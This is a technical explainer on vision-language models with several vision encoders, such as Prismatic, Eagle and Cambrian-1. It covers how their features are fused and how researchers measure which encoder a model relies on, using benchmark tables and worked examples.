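# Vision-language models with several vision encoders, and how to tell which encoder the model uses

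## Why some models use several vision encoders, and what it means to rely on one

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and writes text in reply. Most such models join a language model to a separately developed vision encoder, which turns the image into a grid of feature vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small region. From 2023 on, several research groups built models with two to five vision encoders that all process the same image. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, give the usual reason, which is that encoders with different training should capture different aspects of a picture, from its overall meaning to fine detail. They doubt that this happens in practice. Testing this requires a way to find out which encoder an answer depends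 on, and the several existing methods sometimes give different results.

### From image to answer with one encoder

*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of a model with a single vision encoder. CLIP, for years the default encoder, divides a photograph of 336 by 336 pixels into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. For each patch it outputs a feature vector, typically about a thousand numbers long. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of sky also contains some information about a roof below it.

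A language model cannot take these vectors as they are, because its own inputs have a different length and a different meaning. A small trained network, the projector, therefore maps each vector into the language model's input space (4,096 numbers per item for Vicuna-7B, a common choice in this research). The results are the visual tokens. They go in front of the question's word tokens, and the language model writes its answer from the whole sequence. With V for the encoder, F for the projector, E for the step that turns words into vectors, x for the image and q for the question:

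answer = LM([F(V(x)); E(q)])

Training adjusts the weights so that the reference answer becomes more probable. Some developers train the projector and the language model and leave the encoder unchanged ("frozen"); others train all three.

The encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model, as *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If V gives two different images the same features, no language model can tell them apart, however large it is. Finer patches or larger images preserve more visual information but require more computation. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that doubling the side of the image makes four times as many patches, so the language model's attention step, which compares every token with every other, takes sixteen times as much computation. That is one reason to look for a better encoder,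 or a second one, before enlarging the image.

### The encoders and their training

Seven encoders recur in this research, and their training differs a good deal.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Training pulled each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions, which favours what captions tend to mention, such as kinds of object, scenes and styles. Google trained SigLIP on the same sort of pairs with a different loss function. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. The version in these models comes from OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, so it was also trained to match images with text, but it takes images of 1,024 pixels a side and keeps small print legible. Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) compared more than 20 encoders in *Cambrian-1* and suspect that these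 networks also learned to read from the matching data, since many web images contain text.

DINOv2, from Meta, learned from 142 million images and no text. Its training rewards features that stay stable across different views of the same picture. This favours shape, layout and visual detail, but does not specifically reward reading letters. SAM, also from Meta, learned to trace the outlines of objects, a task called segmentation. Pix2Struct learned to turn screenshots into structured text, which favours documents.

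The name EVA-02 covers several networks. Eagle, a family of NVIDIA models with up to five encoders, uses EVA-02-L-Det, which was trained for object detection (drawing boxes around objects and naming them). The EVA-CLIP-02 in Cambrian-1's catalogue was trained on image-text pairs, so findings about one encoder may not hold for the other.

In *Eagle*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a model around each of six encoders. The results below are from three of their benchmarks, with the encoder frozen. OCRBench tests text reading and is scored out of 1,000, POPE tests whether the model can tell if a named object is in the picture, and GQA contains questions about everyday scenes.

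| Encoder | Image side (pixels) | OCRBench | POPE | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 448 | 299 | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 1,024 | 404 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| DINOv2 | 448 | 41 | 85.3 | 62.4 |
| SAM | 1,024 | 38 | 84.3 | 57.3 |
| EVA-02 (detection) | 1,024 | 123 | 88.5 | 63.1 |
| Pix2Struct | 1,024 | 460 | 79.2 | 53.1 |

On text reading, the best of these encoders scores twelve times as high as the worst, while on GQA the best and worst are about ten points apart. Resolution alone does not explain the gap in text reading, because SAM receives the large image and reads almost no text, and CLIP scores far higher than DINOv2 at the same image size.

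Shi and colleagues also ran the test with the encoder's weights free to change. EVA-02's OCRBench score rose from 123 to 358, while DINOv2's rose only from 41 to 45. A detection network like EVA-02 can therefore learn to read text fairly well when developers train it inside a vision-language model, so an encoder's pretraining is only a rough guide to what it will contribute.

### The case for mixing encoders

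Much of the argument for a second encoder goes back to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), in which Shengbang Tong and five co-authors looked for visual differences that CLIP misses. They searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", images whose CLIP vectors were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction) but whose DINOv2 vectors were clearly different (below 0.6). They identified the differences in 150 of these pairs by hand and wrote 300 simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. These pairs and questions make up the MMVP benchmark. A model scores on a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so random guessing gives a score of 25 percent.

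People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. All the models available in late 2023 except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below random guessing. These figures are dated, but most of the studies of multi-encoder models still use the test.

The paper sorts the failures into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and colour. It argues that a bigger or newer CLIP is not enough to fix them, because scaling up clearly helped with only two of the nine on a simplified image-text version of the test. The paper's table shows somewhat more improvement than that suggests, with the average rising from 19.3 percent for OpenAI's CLIP to 39.3 percent for the best of its successors.

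They then gave LLaVA, an open vision-language model built on CLIP, some DINOv2 features as well. Their first attempt was a weighted sum of the two encoders' features. With three parts DINOv2 to one part CLIP, MMVP rose from 5.5 to 18.7 percent, but the score on a test of following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Interleaving avoided that trade. Each encoder got its own projector, and the tokens went to the language model alternately, one from CLIP and one from DINOv2 for the same place in the image, 512 in all. MMVP came to 16.7 percent and instruction-following to 82.8. (The paper reports the MMVP gain as 10.7 points, measured against a CLIP-only model with larger images, which scored 6.0. Against the model with images of the same size the gain is 11.2.)

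This result is weaker evidence than the headline gain suggests, because the test uses only pairs on which CLIP fails and DINOv2 does not. That favours DINOv2 by construction, and pairs chosen the other way round would favour CLIP. The gain shrank on LLaVA-1.5, which had a better training recipe and about four times as many instruction examples. Interleaving raised its MMVP score from 24.7 to 28.0 percent, or five pairs out of 150, far less than the new recipe had raised it. CLIP's failures also may not carry over to the models built on it. The search compared one summary vector per image, whereas a vision-language model receives hundreds of patch vectors, which may well preserve the dog's direction. However, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP did badly on largely the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7, though over only nine patterns.

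Combining encoders became popular anyway. Karamcheti and colleagues believe that adding DINOv2 helps because its low-level spatial information complements the "semantic" features of CLIP and SigLIP. Controlled comparisons of CLIP and DINOv2 only partly support this. *From Structure to Synergy* (2026), a survey, lists Eagle among the models that add separate experts for text reading, detection and segmentation. Eagle's largest recommended version, Eagle-X5, combines CLIP, ConvNeXt, EVA-02, Pix2Struct and SAM, while Cambrian-1 combines CLIP, SigLIP, ConvNeXt and DINOv2. A trained model may still rely on its encoders unevenly. When Wang and colleagues later masked the encoders of the interleaved model, performance fell far more without one than without the other.

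### Four families of questions

Whether an encoder matters depends on the question, so most studies report results by question type. The usual grouping comes from Tong and colleagues, who trained 23 models with different vision encoders and used principal component analysis to find benchmarks whose scores rose and fell together. They found four clusters. The MMMU benchmark correlated with little else, so they placed it by the content of its questions.

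| Family | Benchmarks | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| General | MME (perception part), MMBench, SEED-Bench, GQA | Objects, attributes and relations in ordinary pictures |
| Knowledge | ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista, AI2D | School and university problems with a figure |
| OCR & Chart | ChartQA, OCRBench, TextVQA, DocVQA | Writing in photographs, documents and charts |
| Vision-Centric | MMVP, RealWorldQA, CV-Bench (2D and 3D) | Visual detail, counting, position, depth |

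The OCR (optical character recognition) family is the best of the four for telling encoders apart, because a model that cannot make out the letters usually cannot answer. The Knowledge family is the worst, because models barely need the image to answer its questions. When Tong and colleagues removed the image, scores on all four Knowledge benchmarks dropped by less than five points. The other families share this problem to some extent. On GQA and TextVQA, models without the image still scored nearly 40 points above guessing.

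Vision-Centric is the natural category to check for spatial ability, but it also tests other skills. CV-Bench, which Tong and colleagues made from older vision datasets, has 2,638 questions: 650 ask where one object lies relative to another, 600 ask which object is closer to the camera, 600 ask which is closer to a third object, and 788 ask for a count. MMVP mixes questions about orientation and viewpoint with others about colour, the state of objects and even text. An encoder could therefore raise the Vision-Centric average just by capturing finer detail, without improving the model's spatial understanding. GQA also contains many spatial questions, but it is in the General category.

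Studies also calculate the averages differently. Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, count the two halves of CV-Bench as separate benchmarks, so CV-Bench supplies half of their Vision-Centric score. Wang and colleagues count it once, so it supplies a third. They also report an MMVP score of 71.00 percent for one Eagle model, which is impossible when scoring 150 pairs (106 correct pairs give 70.67 percent and 107 give 71.33). They must have scored single questions, where guessing earns 50 percent instead of 25. Vision-Centric scores from different papers should not be compared without checking how each paper scored and averaged the benchmarks.

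### Four things "using an encoder" can mean

An encoder's stream is the set of features it contributes to a multi-encoder model. The question of whether the model uses a stream can mean four different things.

- **Content:** does the stream contain the information that the answer requires?
- **Masking:** how much worse does the trained model do when its stream goes blank?
- **Retraining:** how much worse would a model have been if its developers had never included the encoder?
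- **Swapping:** does the answer change when the stream carries different content, say the features of another image?

In an invented example, a model with a CLIP stream and a ConvNeXt stream correctly reads 90 out of 100 street signs. A researcher who wants to know whether it uses ConvNeXt can get very different answers.

She first trains a small text reader on the ConvNeXt stream alone. It reads 85 of the 90 signs, so the stream clearly contains the names. Next she replaces that stream with zeros in the finished model, which then reads only 25 signs, so the model looks heavily dependent on ConvNeXt. Then she trains a new model from scratch with CLIP only, and it reads 88, so ConvNeXt was nearly unnecessary. Finally she returns to the original model and gives it the CLIP features of a sign that says "Elm Street" and the ConvNeXt features of one that says "Oak Street". It answers "Elm Street".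 She repeats this for all 90 signs, and in 87 cases the answer matches the sign that supplied the CLIP features.

All four results can be true of one model. This model takes the letters from CLIP. ConvNeXt's stream also contains them, but they hardly influence the answer. The collapse under masking came from the zeros themselves, because the projector had never received a blank stream in training and its output for one was useless. If the model had answered "Oak Street", that would mean it takes the letters from ConvNeXt, and the 88 signs would show only that it could have learned to take them from CLIP.

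The most useful test depends on the reader's purpose. An engineer choosing encoders for the next model needs the retraining result, and one who wants to switch off an encoder in a deployed model to save time needs the masking result. For a user who wants to know where a particular answer came from, swapping comes closest. Ding and colleagues distinguish masking, which shows what a finished model does when an encoder is switched off, from retraining, which shows what a model would have learned without that encoder. They hold that the sizes of the two effects are not comparable, so they compare only the order in which each method ranks the encoders.

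Content differs from the other three because a stream can contain a lot of information that the language model never uses. The word *reliance* is therefore best used for how much a model's answers change when someone removes or alters a stream, and it means little unless that change is specified. In the example, the model's reliance on ConvNeXt is 65 signs when measured by zeroing, 2 by retraining and 3 by swapping.

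## Joining features patch by patch in Prismatic and Eagle

Prismatic and Eagle use channel concatenation, which joins the encoders' feature vectors for the same patch into one longer vector, so every visual token contains features from every encoder. The interleaved model in *Eyes Wide Shut?* uses a form of sequence concatenation, in which CLIP and DINOv2 keep separate tokens and each added encoder lengthens the visual part of the input. Wang and colleagues list 17 models with several encoders, and channel concatenation is the most common method, used by five of them. The choice of method affects attribution because it determines how far a researcher can separate the encoders' features again.

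### From several grids to one row of tokens

Prismatic's pairing of DINOv2 and SigLIP is the simplest case. Both encoders receive the image at 384 by 384 pixels and divide it into 27 rows of 27 patches, or 729 patches of 14 by 14 pixels each. For each patch, DINOv2 outputs 1,024 numbers and SigLIP outputs 1,152. The model joins the two lists end to end, and the projector turns the resulting 2,176 numbers into one token of 4,096 numbers for Vicuna-7B. The language model receives 729 visual tokens, as many as it would get from SigLIP alone.

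Other encoders produce grids of different sizes, which the model has to match first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eagle 2*, describe a model that does this with SigLIP and ConvNeXt. For one square piece of an image it works as follows:

1. SigLIP receives the piece at 448 pixels a side and outputs a 32 by 32 grid with 1,152 numbers per patch. ConvNeXt receives it at 512 pixels and outputs a 16 by 16 grid with 3,072 numbers per region.
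2. The model stacks each block of two by two SigLIP patches into one vector of 4,608 numbers, an operation called pixel shuffle. SigLIP's grid is now also 16 by 16, and no number has been lost.
3. At each of the 256 positions the model joins the two vectors into one of 7,680 numbers.
4. A two-layer projector maps each of these to 3,584 numbers, the input size of Qwen2.5-7B.

If the projector's middle layer is also 3,584 wide, it has about 40.4 million weights, close to the 40.0 million in the paper.

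The first Eagle uses a common grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 tokens. CLIP at 448 pixels and ConvNeXt at 1,024 pixels already produce this grid. SAM's grid is finer, so the model stacks neighbouring patches. It resizes the EVA-02 and Pix2Struct grids by interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring vectors and so loses some detail.

With sequence concatenation, five encoders of 1,024 patches each would supply 5,120 visual tokens, and attention would compare 25 times as many pairs of them as with channel concatenation. Shi and colleagues measured the slowdown for smaller sets of encoders. With CLIP and ConvNeXt, the whole model generated 46.1 tokens per second under sequence concatenation and 47.3 under channel concatenation. With SAM as a third encoder, the figures were 40.3 and 46.3. Channel concatenation doesn't reduce the encoders' computation, because they all have to run either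 way.

### What the projector does to the parts

Call the two encoders' vectors for one patch *a* and *b*. A linear projector multiplies the joined vector by a weight matrix W. Some columns of W multiply only the numbers in *a* and the others only those in *b*, so W splits into two blocks:

W[a; b] = W₁a + W₂b

Channel concatenation with a linear projector is in effect a sum of the streams with learned weights, so a researcher can calculate each stream's part of the token exactly. Setting *b* to zero removes W₂b and leaves W₁a unchanged. A constant bias term, if the projector has one, belongs to neither stream.

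Most current models use a projector with a nonlinear step. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, give the usual form, which in slightly different letters is:

token = U · GELU(Wx + c) + d

Here x is the joined vector, U and W are weight matrices, and c and d are biases. GELU multiplies each number h by Φ(h), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below h. Large positive numbers pass almost unchanged, and large negative ones become almost zero. Each encoder's features add a separate term to h, but the output of GELU generally can't be split into one term per encoder.

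Suppose that CLIP contributes 2 and DINOv2 contributes −1 to a unit in the middle layer, with no bias. GELU turns their sum, 1, into 0.84. Applied to each contribution separately, GELU gives 1.95 for CLIP and −0.16 for DINOv2, which add up to 1.80. The credit each encoder gets therefore depends on which one is added first, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either order. CLIP adds 1.95 if it comes first and 1.00 if it comes second, while DINOv2 adds −0.16 if it comes first and −1.11 if it comes second.

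The interaction would be much stronger if DINOv2 contributed −6. The unit's output would then be almost zero, and CLIP's contribution of 2 would have little effect. DINOv2 would control whether the unit passes on information from CLIP, so blanking the DINOv2 stream would also change what the language model receives from CLIP.

For a single image, a researcher can partly work around this by holding Φ(h) at its actual value, 0.84 in the example, and splitting only h. CLIP's share is then 1.68 and DINOv2's is −0.84, which add up to the unit's output of 0.84. But Φ(h) depends on both streams, so these shares do not predict the effect of removing one. Without DINOv2, the unit's output would be 1.95, not 1.68.

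The scale of the features matters too. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured the norm (length) of encoders' feature vectors on 1,000 benchmark images and found an average of 29.3 for CLIP and 71.8 for SigLIP. If a developer joined these two encoders' features and gave the projector random starting weights of equal spread, SigLIP's typical contribution to a unit in the projector's middle layer would be nearly two and a half times CLIP's. Before training began, SigLIP would account for about 86 percent of the variation in that unit, whatever the features contained.

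Training can correct this by increasing the weights on the weaker stream. If one stream supplies 1 and another supplies 10, and both have a weight of 0.5, their contributions are 0.5 and 5. Raising the first weight to 5 would make them equal. Plain gradient descent does this slowly, because the update to each weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so the first weight moves a tenth as far as the second. AdamW, the optimiser in Prismatic, gives both weights steps of similar size, but each step still changes the stronger stream's contribution ten times as much.

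Some evidence suggests that training leaves large differences of scale in place. In the finished LLaVA-1.5, Li and colleagues found an average norm of 40 for visual tokens after the projector, against 1.1 for text tokens. This compares images with text, not two encoders, but the projector could have adjusted the scale there too. So neither a stream's norm nor the size of its weights is a good measure of its influence, because large weights may only be making up for small features.

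### Prismatic: better boxes, worse reading

For Prismatic, Karamcheti and colleagues reproduced LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-7B and CLIP, then changed one design choice at a time from that base model. When they compared encoders, they used the same language model, 665,000 training examples, learning rate, random seed and data order, and always trained for one pass through the data. They also froze the encoders, so each stream in a fused model holds exactly the features its encoder would produce alone.

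Prismatic VLMs first tested four encoders individually at 224 pixels: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained to classify ImageNet photos. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, SigLIP scored 40.5, CLIP 36.6, DINOv2 12.6 and the classifier 12.3. On RefCOCO, where the model must write the coordinates of a box around the object that a phrase describes, CLIP scored 59.9, SigLIP 57.9, the classifier 43.2 and DINOv2 28.7.

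Prismatic then added DINOv2 to CLIP at 336 pixels and to SigLIP at 384. The scores below are for images squeezed or stretched to a square.

| Benchmark | SigLIP | SigLIP + DINOv2 | CLIP | CLIP + DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO (boxes) | 61.4 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 71.1 |
| RefCOCO+ (boxes, appearance only) | 55.8 | 67.3 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| RefCOCOg (boxes, long descriptions) | 56.8 | 67.9 | 59.9 | 65.3 |
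| OCID-Ref (boxes, cluttered scenes) | 41.5 | 52.8 | 44.2 | 47.7 |
| TextVQA (text reading) | 54.9 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 15.7 |
| VQAv2 (general) | 78.8 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 75.9 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 63.6 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| VizWiz (general, some unanswerable) | 57.5 | 61.1 | 56.0 | 55.3 |
| TallyQA (counting) | 65.5 | 67.6 | 62.9 | 65.0 |
| POPE (is the object there?) | 86.5 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 87.3 |
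| VSR (spatial relations, true or false) | 51.5 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 54.9 | 54.8 | 54.4 | 52.5 |

Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP raised all four localisation scores by 11 to 12.5 points, or by 5 to 9 points when images were padded to a square. Counting and object presence scores rose by about 2 points, and text reading fell by 2.7. Averaged over the benchmarks, the improvement from adding DINOv2 was statistically significant for SigLIP (p = 0.002) but not for CLIP (p = 0.37).

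Adding DINOv2 to CLIP lowered the TextVQA score from 49.7 to 15.7, almost as low as DINOv2's score alone, and the result was just as bad with padded images. The fused model still received all the frozen CLIP features. A projector with zero weights for the DINOv2 half would have given the language model the same input as before, so the fused model could have read text as well as the CLIP model, but it did not learn to. The paper reports the drop without explaining it. A mismatch in feature scale is one possible cause, but the experiments give no reason to favor it over other training problems.

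Models with a single encoder can also do very badly on one kind of task, as the fused CLIP pair did. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla used Prismatic's code to build models on three sizes of ViTDet, an encoder trained for object detection. Under the same training recipe, the model with the smallest encoder averaged 43.7 on localisation, the middle one 13.1 and the largest 35.4.

Karamcheti and colleagues attribute the gains to low-level spatial information in DINOv2, but none of their experiments tests this. The explanation fits the fact that the gains were mostly in localisation. It fits less well with DINOv2 having the lowest localisation score of the four encoders when used alone. Perhaps the language model can use DINOv2's spatial information only when it also has features from a text-aligned encoder that identify the objects. Every fused pair included DINOv2, so we can't tell from these results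 whether pairing two other encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, would have helped as much.

Some of the gain may come from faster learning. With padded images, adding DINOv2 to CLIP raised the RefCOCO score from 64.1 to 72.4, but training the CLIP-only model for a second pass over the data raised it to 71.2. Faster learning cannot be the whole explanation, because among the final Prismatic models, which had two passes and more data, SigLIP alone reached 70.9 and SigLIP with DINOv2 reached 77.8.

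More accurate bounding boxes also do not necessarily mean better answers to spatial questions. VSR, the benchmark devoted to spatial relations, is uninformative in the main comparison because nearly every model scored what it would get by always giving the more common answer. The scores changed when the researchers replaced Vicuna with Llama-2, with SigLIP at 65.1, SigLIP with DINOv2 at 66.3, and CLIP alone at 66.6. On this evidence, DINOv2 clearly helps a model locate objects but has little effect on true-or-false questions about how they are arranged.

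### Eagle: fusion methods and pre-alignment

Eagle updates the encoders' weights during training, which Prismatic had found harmful. In Prismatic, it lowered the RefCOCO score from 64.1 to 42.6. Eagle's results partly agree. With CLIP at its original 336 pixels, unfreezing the encoder lowered Eagle's average score over 11 benchmarks, each scaled to 1,000, from 616.5 to 562.6. At 448 pixels, unfreezing raised the score from 589.7 to 670.5, apparently because CLIP needs the extra training to handle an image size it was not trained on. For attribution, training the encoders means that Eagle's streams no longer hold the original encoders' features, and each encoder may have adapted to the others.

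Shi and colleagues compared five ways of merging features from CLIP and ConvNeXt. One, LLaVA-HR, inserts ConvNeXt's high-resolution features into CLIP through an adapter. Two others, Mini-Gemini and deformable attention, use CLIP's tokens to look up ConvNeXt features by cross-attention.

| Method | Visual tokens | Average | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence concatenation | 2,048 | 690.5 | 532 |
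| Channel concatenation | 1,024 | 681.5 | 551 |
| LLaVA-HR | 1,024 | 678.7 | 498 |
| Deformable attention | 1,024 | 674.3 | 463 |
| Mini-Gemini | 1,024 | 672.5 | 478 |

The paper recommends channel concatenation for its performance and efficiency, and the case for efficiency is stronger. With two encoders, sequence concatenation scored nine points higher, but about two thirds of that gap comes from VizWiz, where the channel model scored an unusually low 48.0. With SAM added as a third encoder, channel concatenation scored higher (690.4 against 686.2). The result on text is clearer, since all three methods that feed ConvNeXt's features into CLIP's stream scored below ConvNeXt alone on OCRBench, where it reached 518.

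ConvNeXt alone also averaged 682.1, slightly above its channel concatenation with CLIP. Shi and colleagues suspected that encoders not trained on text fit poorly with the language model and with one another, so they added a step called pre-alignment. First, they train each of these encoders separately on next-word prediction, with its own projector and a frozen language model. Next, they combine the encoders and train them together with a shared projector. Finally, they train the whole model on instructions and questions. The table gives the average score for CLIP plus one other encoder.

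| Added to CLIP | Frozen | Frozen, pre-aligned | Trainable | Trainable, pre-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 630.6 | 648.5 | 662.5 | 672.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 652.0 | 670.1 | 681.5 | 686.2 |
| Pix2Struct | 653.5 | 665.7 | 673.7 | 680.4 |
| EVA-02 | 630.2 | 645.2 | 659.2 | 668.2 |

Pre-alignment raised the score in every case, by 12 to 18 points with frozen encoders and by 5 to 10 with trainable ones. Unfreezing the encoders helped more than pre-alignment did. A trainable CLIP alone scored 670.5, so adding SAM or EVA-02 without pre-alignment made the model worse.

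Pre-alignment helped the five-encoder model more than extra training did. It raised the average from 697.1 to 706.6. Without pre-alignment, a second pass through the final training data raised the average only to 698.3, and using that data in joint pre-training as well, with the encoders unfrozen, raised it to 699.5.

### Adding encoders one at a time

To choose the combination, Shi and colleagues started with CLIP and ConvNeXt and tried each remaining encoder as a third. They kept the best one, then tried each of the rest as a fourth, and so on. They did not use pre-alignment in this search.

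| Encoders | Encoder kept | Average | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CLIP + ConvNeXt (start) | 681.5 | – |
| 3 | EVA-02 | 690.7 | SAM 690.4, DINOv2 685.4, Pix2Struct 685.1 |
| 4 | Pix2Struct | 694.6 | SAM 689.4, DINOv2 688.0 |
| 5 | SAM | 697.1 | DINOv2 684.7 |
| 6 | none | – | DINOv2 686.8 |

(An appendix table in the paper exchanges the DINOv2 and SAM results for three and four encoders. The separate comparison of fusion methods confirms that 690.4 belongs to SAM.)

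Eagle-X4 combines CLIP, ConvNeXt, EVA-02 and Pix2Struct, the best-performing set in the four-encoder round. Eagle-X5 adds SAM. The extra encoders slow processing from 18.1 images per second with the two-encoder set to 3.8 with the X5 set.

Most of the steady rise in the average comes from one benchmark, VizWiz. From two encoders to five, the average grew by 15.6 points, and about ten of those came from VizWiz, which rose from 48.0 to 59.1. But CLIP alone had scored 57.8 and ConvNeXt alone 54.4, so much of the VizWiz gain only makes up for the low score with two encoders. Text reading barely changed, although Pix2Struct specialises in documents. DocVQA went from 77.7 to 78.6 and OCRBench from 551 to 529. RealWorldQA, from the Vision-Centric family, rose from 59.1 to 62.2.

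The order of selection also depends on small score differences. EVA-02 beat SAM to third place by 0.3 points, and a different winner there would have changed every later comparison. This kind of search skips most combinations, so Ding and colleagues later trained all 31 subsets of the X5 encoders. The search also measures how much an encoder adds when developers train with it, but not how much the finished model relies on it, which Wang and colleagues examined by masking.

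DINOv2 produced Prismatic's largest gains, but in Eagle it lowered the score in every round after the third. The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of this difference, because none of Eagle's 11 benchmarks requires a bounding box. Both studies found that adding DINOv2 lowered scores on text benchmarks. In Eagle, adding it to X5 lowered DocVQA from 78.6 to 75.1 and ChartQA from 67.8 to 65.8, which are smaller losses than Prismatic's on TextVQA.

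### Eagle 2 and its successors

Eagle 2 kept channel concatenation but went back to two encoders, SigLIP (replacing CLIP) and ConvNeXt. It dropped EVA-02, Pix2Struct and SAM, as well as the separate pre-alignment of each encoder. To preserve detail, the model cuts a large image into up to 12 tiles and processes each with both encoders, along with one more view of 256 tokens. The smaller 1B and 2B versions use only SigLIP.

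In Li and colleagues' Eagle 2 experiments, adding ConvNeXt to the largest model raised its average over 13 benchmarks from 72.4 to 73.5. The biggest gains were in reading text. The score on InfoVQA, a benchmark of questions about infographics, rose from 73.3 to 77.2, and the OCRBench score rose from 842 to 868. The MathVista score fell from 65.2 to 63.8. The second encoder accounted for a small part of the total improvement, since better data and training had already raised the average from 58.8 to 72.4 with SigLIP as the only encoder.

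*Eagle 2.5* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) returned to a single encoder, which is SigLIP2 according to the project repository of Shi and colleagues. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.4 on InfoVQA and 869 on OCRBench, matching or beating its two-encoder predecessor on the tests where ConvNeXt had helped most. The training data and the version of SigLIP also changed, so these scores don't isolate the effect of removing the second encoder, but a second encoder was evidently not necessary to reach them.

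Several of the same researchers also chose a single encoder for localisation, the task where a second encoder had helped Prismatic most. *LocateAnything* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses MoonViT, which takes images at their original resolution, and trains the model on 138 million queries, mostly for finding objects. Work on encoder pairs continues elsewhere. *CoME-VL* (2026), for example, studies how to merge DINO and SigLIP features layer by layer.

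## Combining encoders by cross-attention in Cambrian-1

Cambrian-1 computes each visual token by cross-attention, which takes a weighted average of feature vectors and calculates the weights from the vectors themselves. The weights add up to one, so each of the model's four encoders receives a share of the attention. Tong and colleagues report these shares for three benchmarks, but there are several reasons not to treat them as showing which encoder the model uses.

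### Choosing the four encoders

Tong and colleagues first compared encoders one at a time, with frozen weights, the same training data and Vicuna-7B as the language model. The table shows how Cambrian-1's four encoders ranked among ten. Nine of the ten learned from image-text pairs, and the exception is DINOv2.

| Encoder | Image side (pixels) | General | Knowledge | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric |
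|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 384 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 1,024 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| CLIP | 336 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| DINOv2 | 518 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

DINOv2 came last in three benchmark families but beat CLIP in Vision-Centric. Its main weakness was again reading text. In another test, with trainable encoders and 336-pixel images, DINOv2 averaged 47.5 on Vision-Centric against CLIP's 50.2, and 18.7 on OCR & Chart against CLIP's 45.5.

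Cambrian-1 then combined encoders by channel concatenation, after interpolating every feature map to a 24 by 24 grid. The family averages below come from the paper's scores for each benchmark, with MME divided by 20. The Knowledge family is omitted because its average varied by less than two points.

| Encoders (frozen) | General | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.0 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
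| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 46.8 | 49.9 |
| CLIP + ConvNeXt | 67.6 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt | 67.7 | 49.9 | 51.3 |
| SigLIP + DINOv2 | 65.5 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| SigLIP + DINOv2 + ConvNeXt | 67.7 | 48.9 | 52.4 |
| All four | 67.2 | 50.1 | 52.6 |

CLIP and ConvNeXt together did better than either alone in all three benchmark families. The evidence for adding DINOv2 is weaker. Cambrian-1 concludes that it helps, especially on Vision-Centric benchmarks, and that it even improves text reading. But adding it to SigLIP and ConvNeXt raised the Vision-Centric score by one point and lowered the OCR & Chart score by one. Within the Vision-Centric family, the score on the half of CV-Bench about depth and distance rose from 56.6 to 60.3, while the score on the half about counting and the relative position of objects fell from 58.8 to 55.7.

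SigLIP averaged 53.1 over all the benchmarks on its own and 51.6 when combined with DINOv2. Interpolation to 576 tokens may explain part of the drop, since SigLIP alone supplies 729. With trainable weights, SigLIP alone averaged 55.3, compared with 54.7 for all four encoders combined. The combinations seem to have used frozen encoders, so unfreezing SigLIP apparently helped more than adding the other three encoders.

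### How the aggregator builds a visual token

Tong and colleagues saw two problems with this kind of concatenation. Interpolation throws away detail from high-resolution encoders, and the model has to treat every encoder the same way everywhere in the image. Their replacement, the spatial vision aggregator (SVA), works as follows:

1. It copies one learned vector, x, to every position of a 24 by 24 grid. Each of the 576 copies will become a visual token.
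2. It resizes the encoders' feature maps so that their sides are multiples of 24. CLIP's map is already 24 by 24, and interpolation shrinks SigLIP's and DINOv2's larger maps to that size. ConvNeXt supplies a map of 96 by 96, which combines features from four depths of the network.
3. Each grid position looks only at the matching part of each map. That is one vector each from CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 and a block of 16 from ConvNeXt, or 19 vectors in total.
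4. Two matrices turn each vector into a key, which determines its weight, and a value, which supplies its content. Every encoder has its own pair of matrices. A further matrix turns x into a query, q.
5. The aggregator compares the query with all 19 keys in one softmax and outputs the weighted average of the values.

With C for the length of the vectors, and s and t running over the 19 of them:

aₛ = exp(q·kₛ / √C) / Σₜ exp(q·kₜ / √C)

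q* = Σₛ aₛvₛ

An encoder's share is the sum of the weights aₛ of its own vectors.

Suppose one grid position covers a small letter, and the scores q·k/√C are 3 for SigLIP, 2 for CLIP and 1 for DINOv2. ConvNeXt's vector for the letter also scores 3, and its other 15 vectors score 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7, 20.1 and fifteen 1s, which add up to 65.3. SigLIP's share of the attention is then 31 percent, CLIP's 11, DINOv2's 4 and ConvNeXt's 54. ConvNeXt's best vector only ties with SigLIP's, but its other 15 vectors add 23 percentage points. If DINOv2's score rose to 3, its share would grow to 24 percent and the other encoders' shares would shrink, even though their features had not changed.

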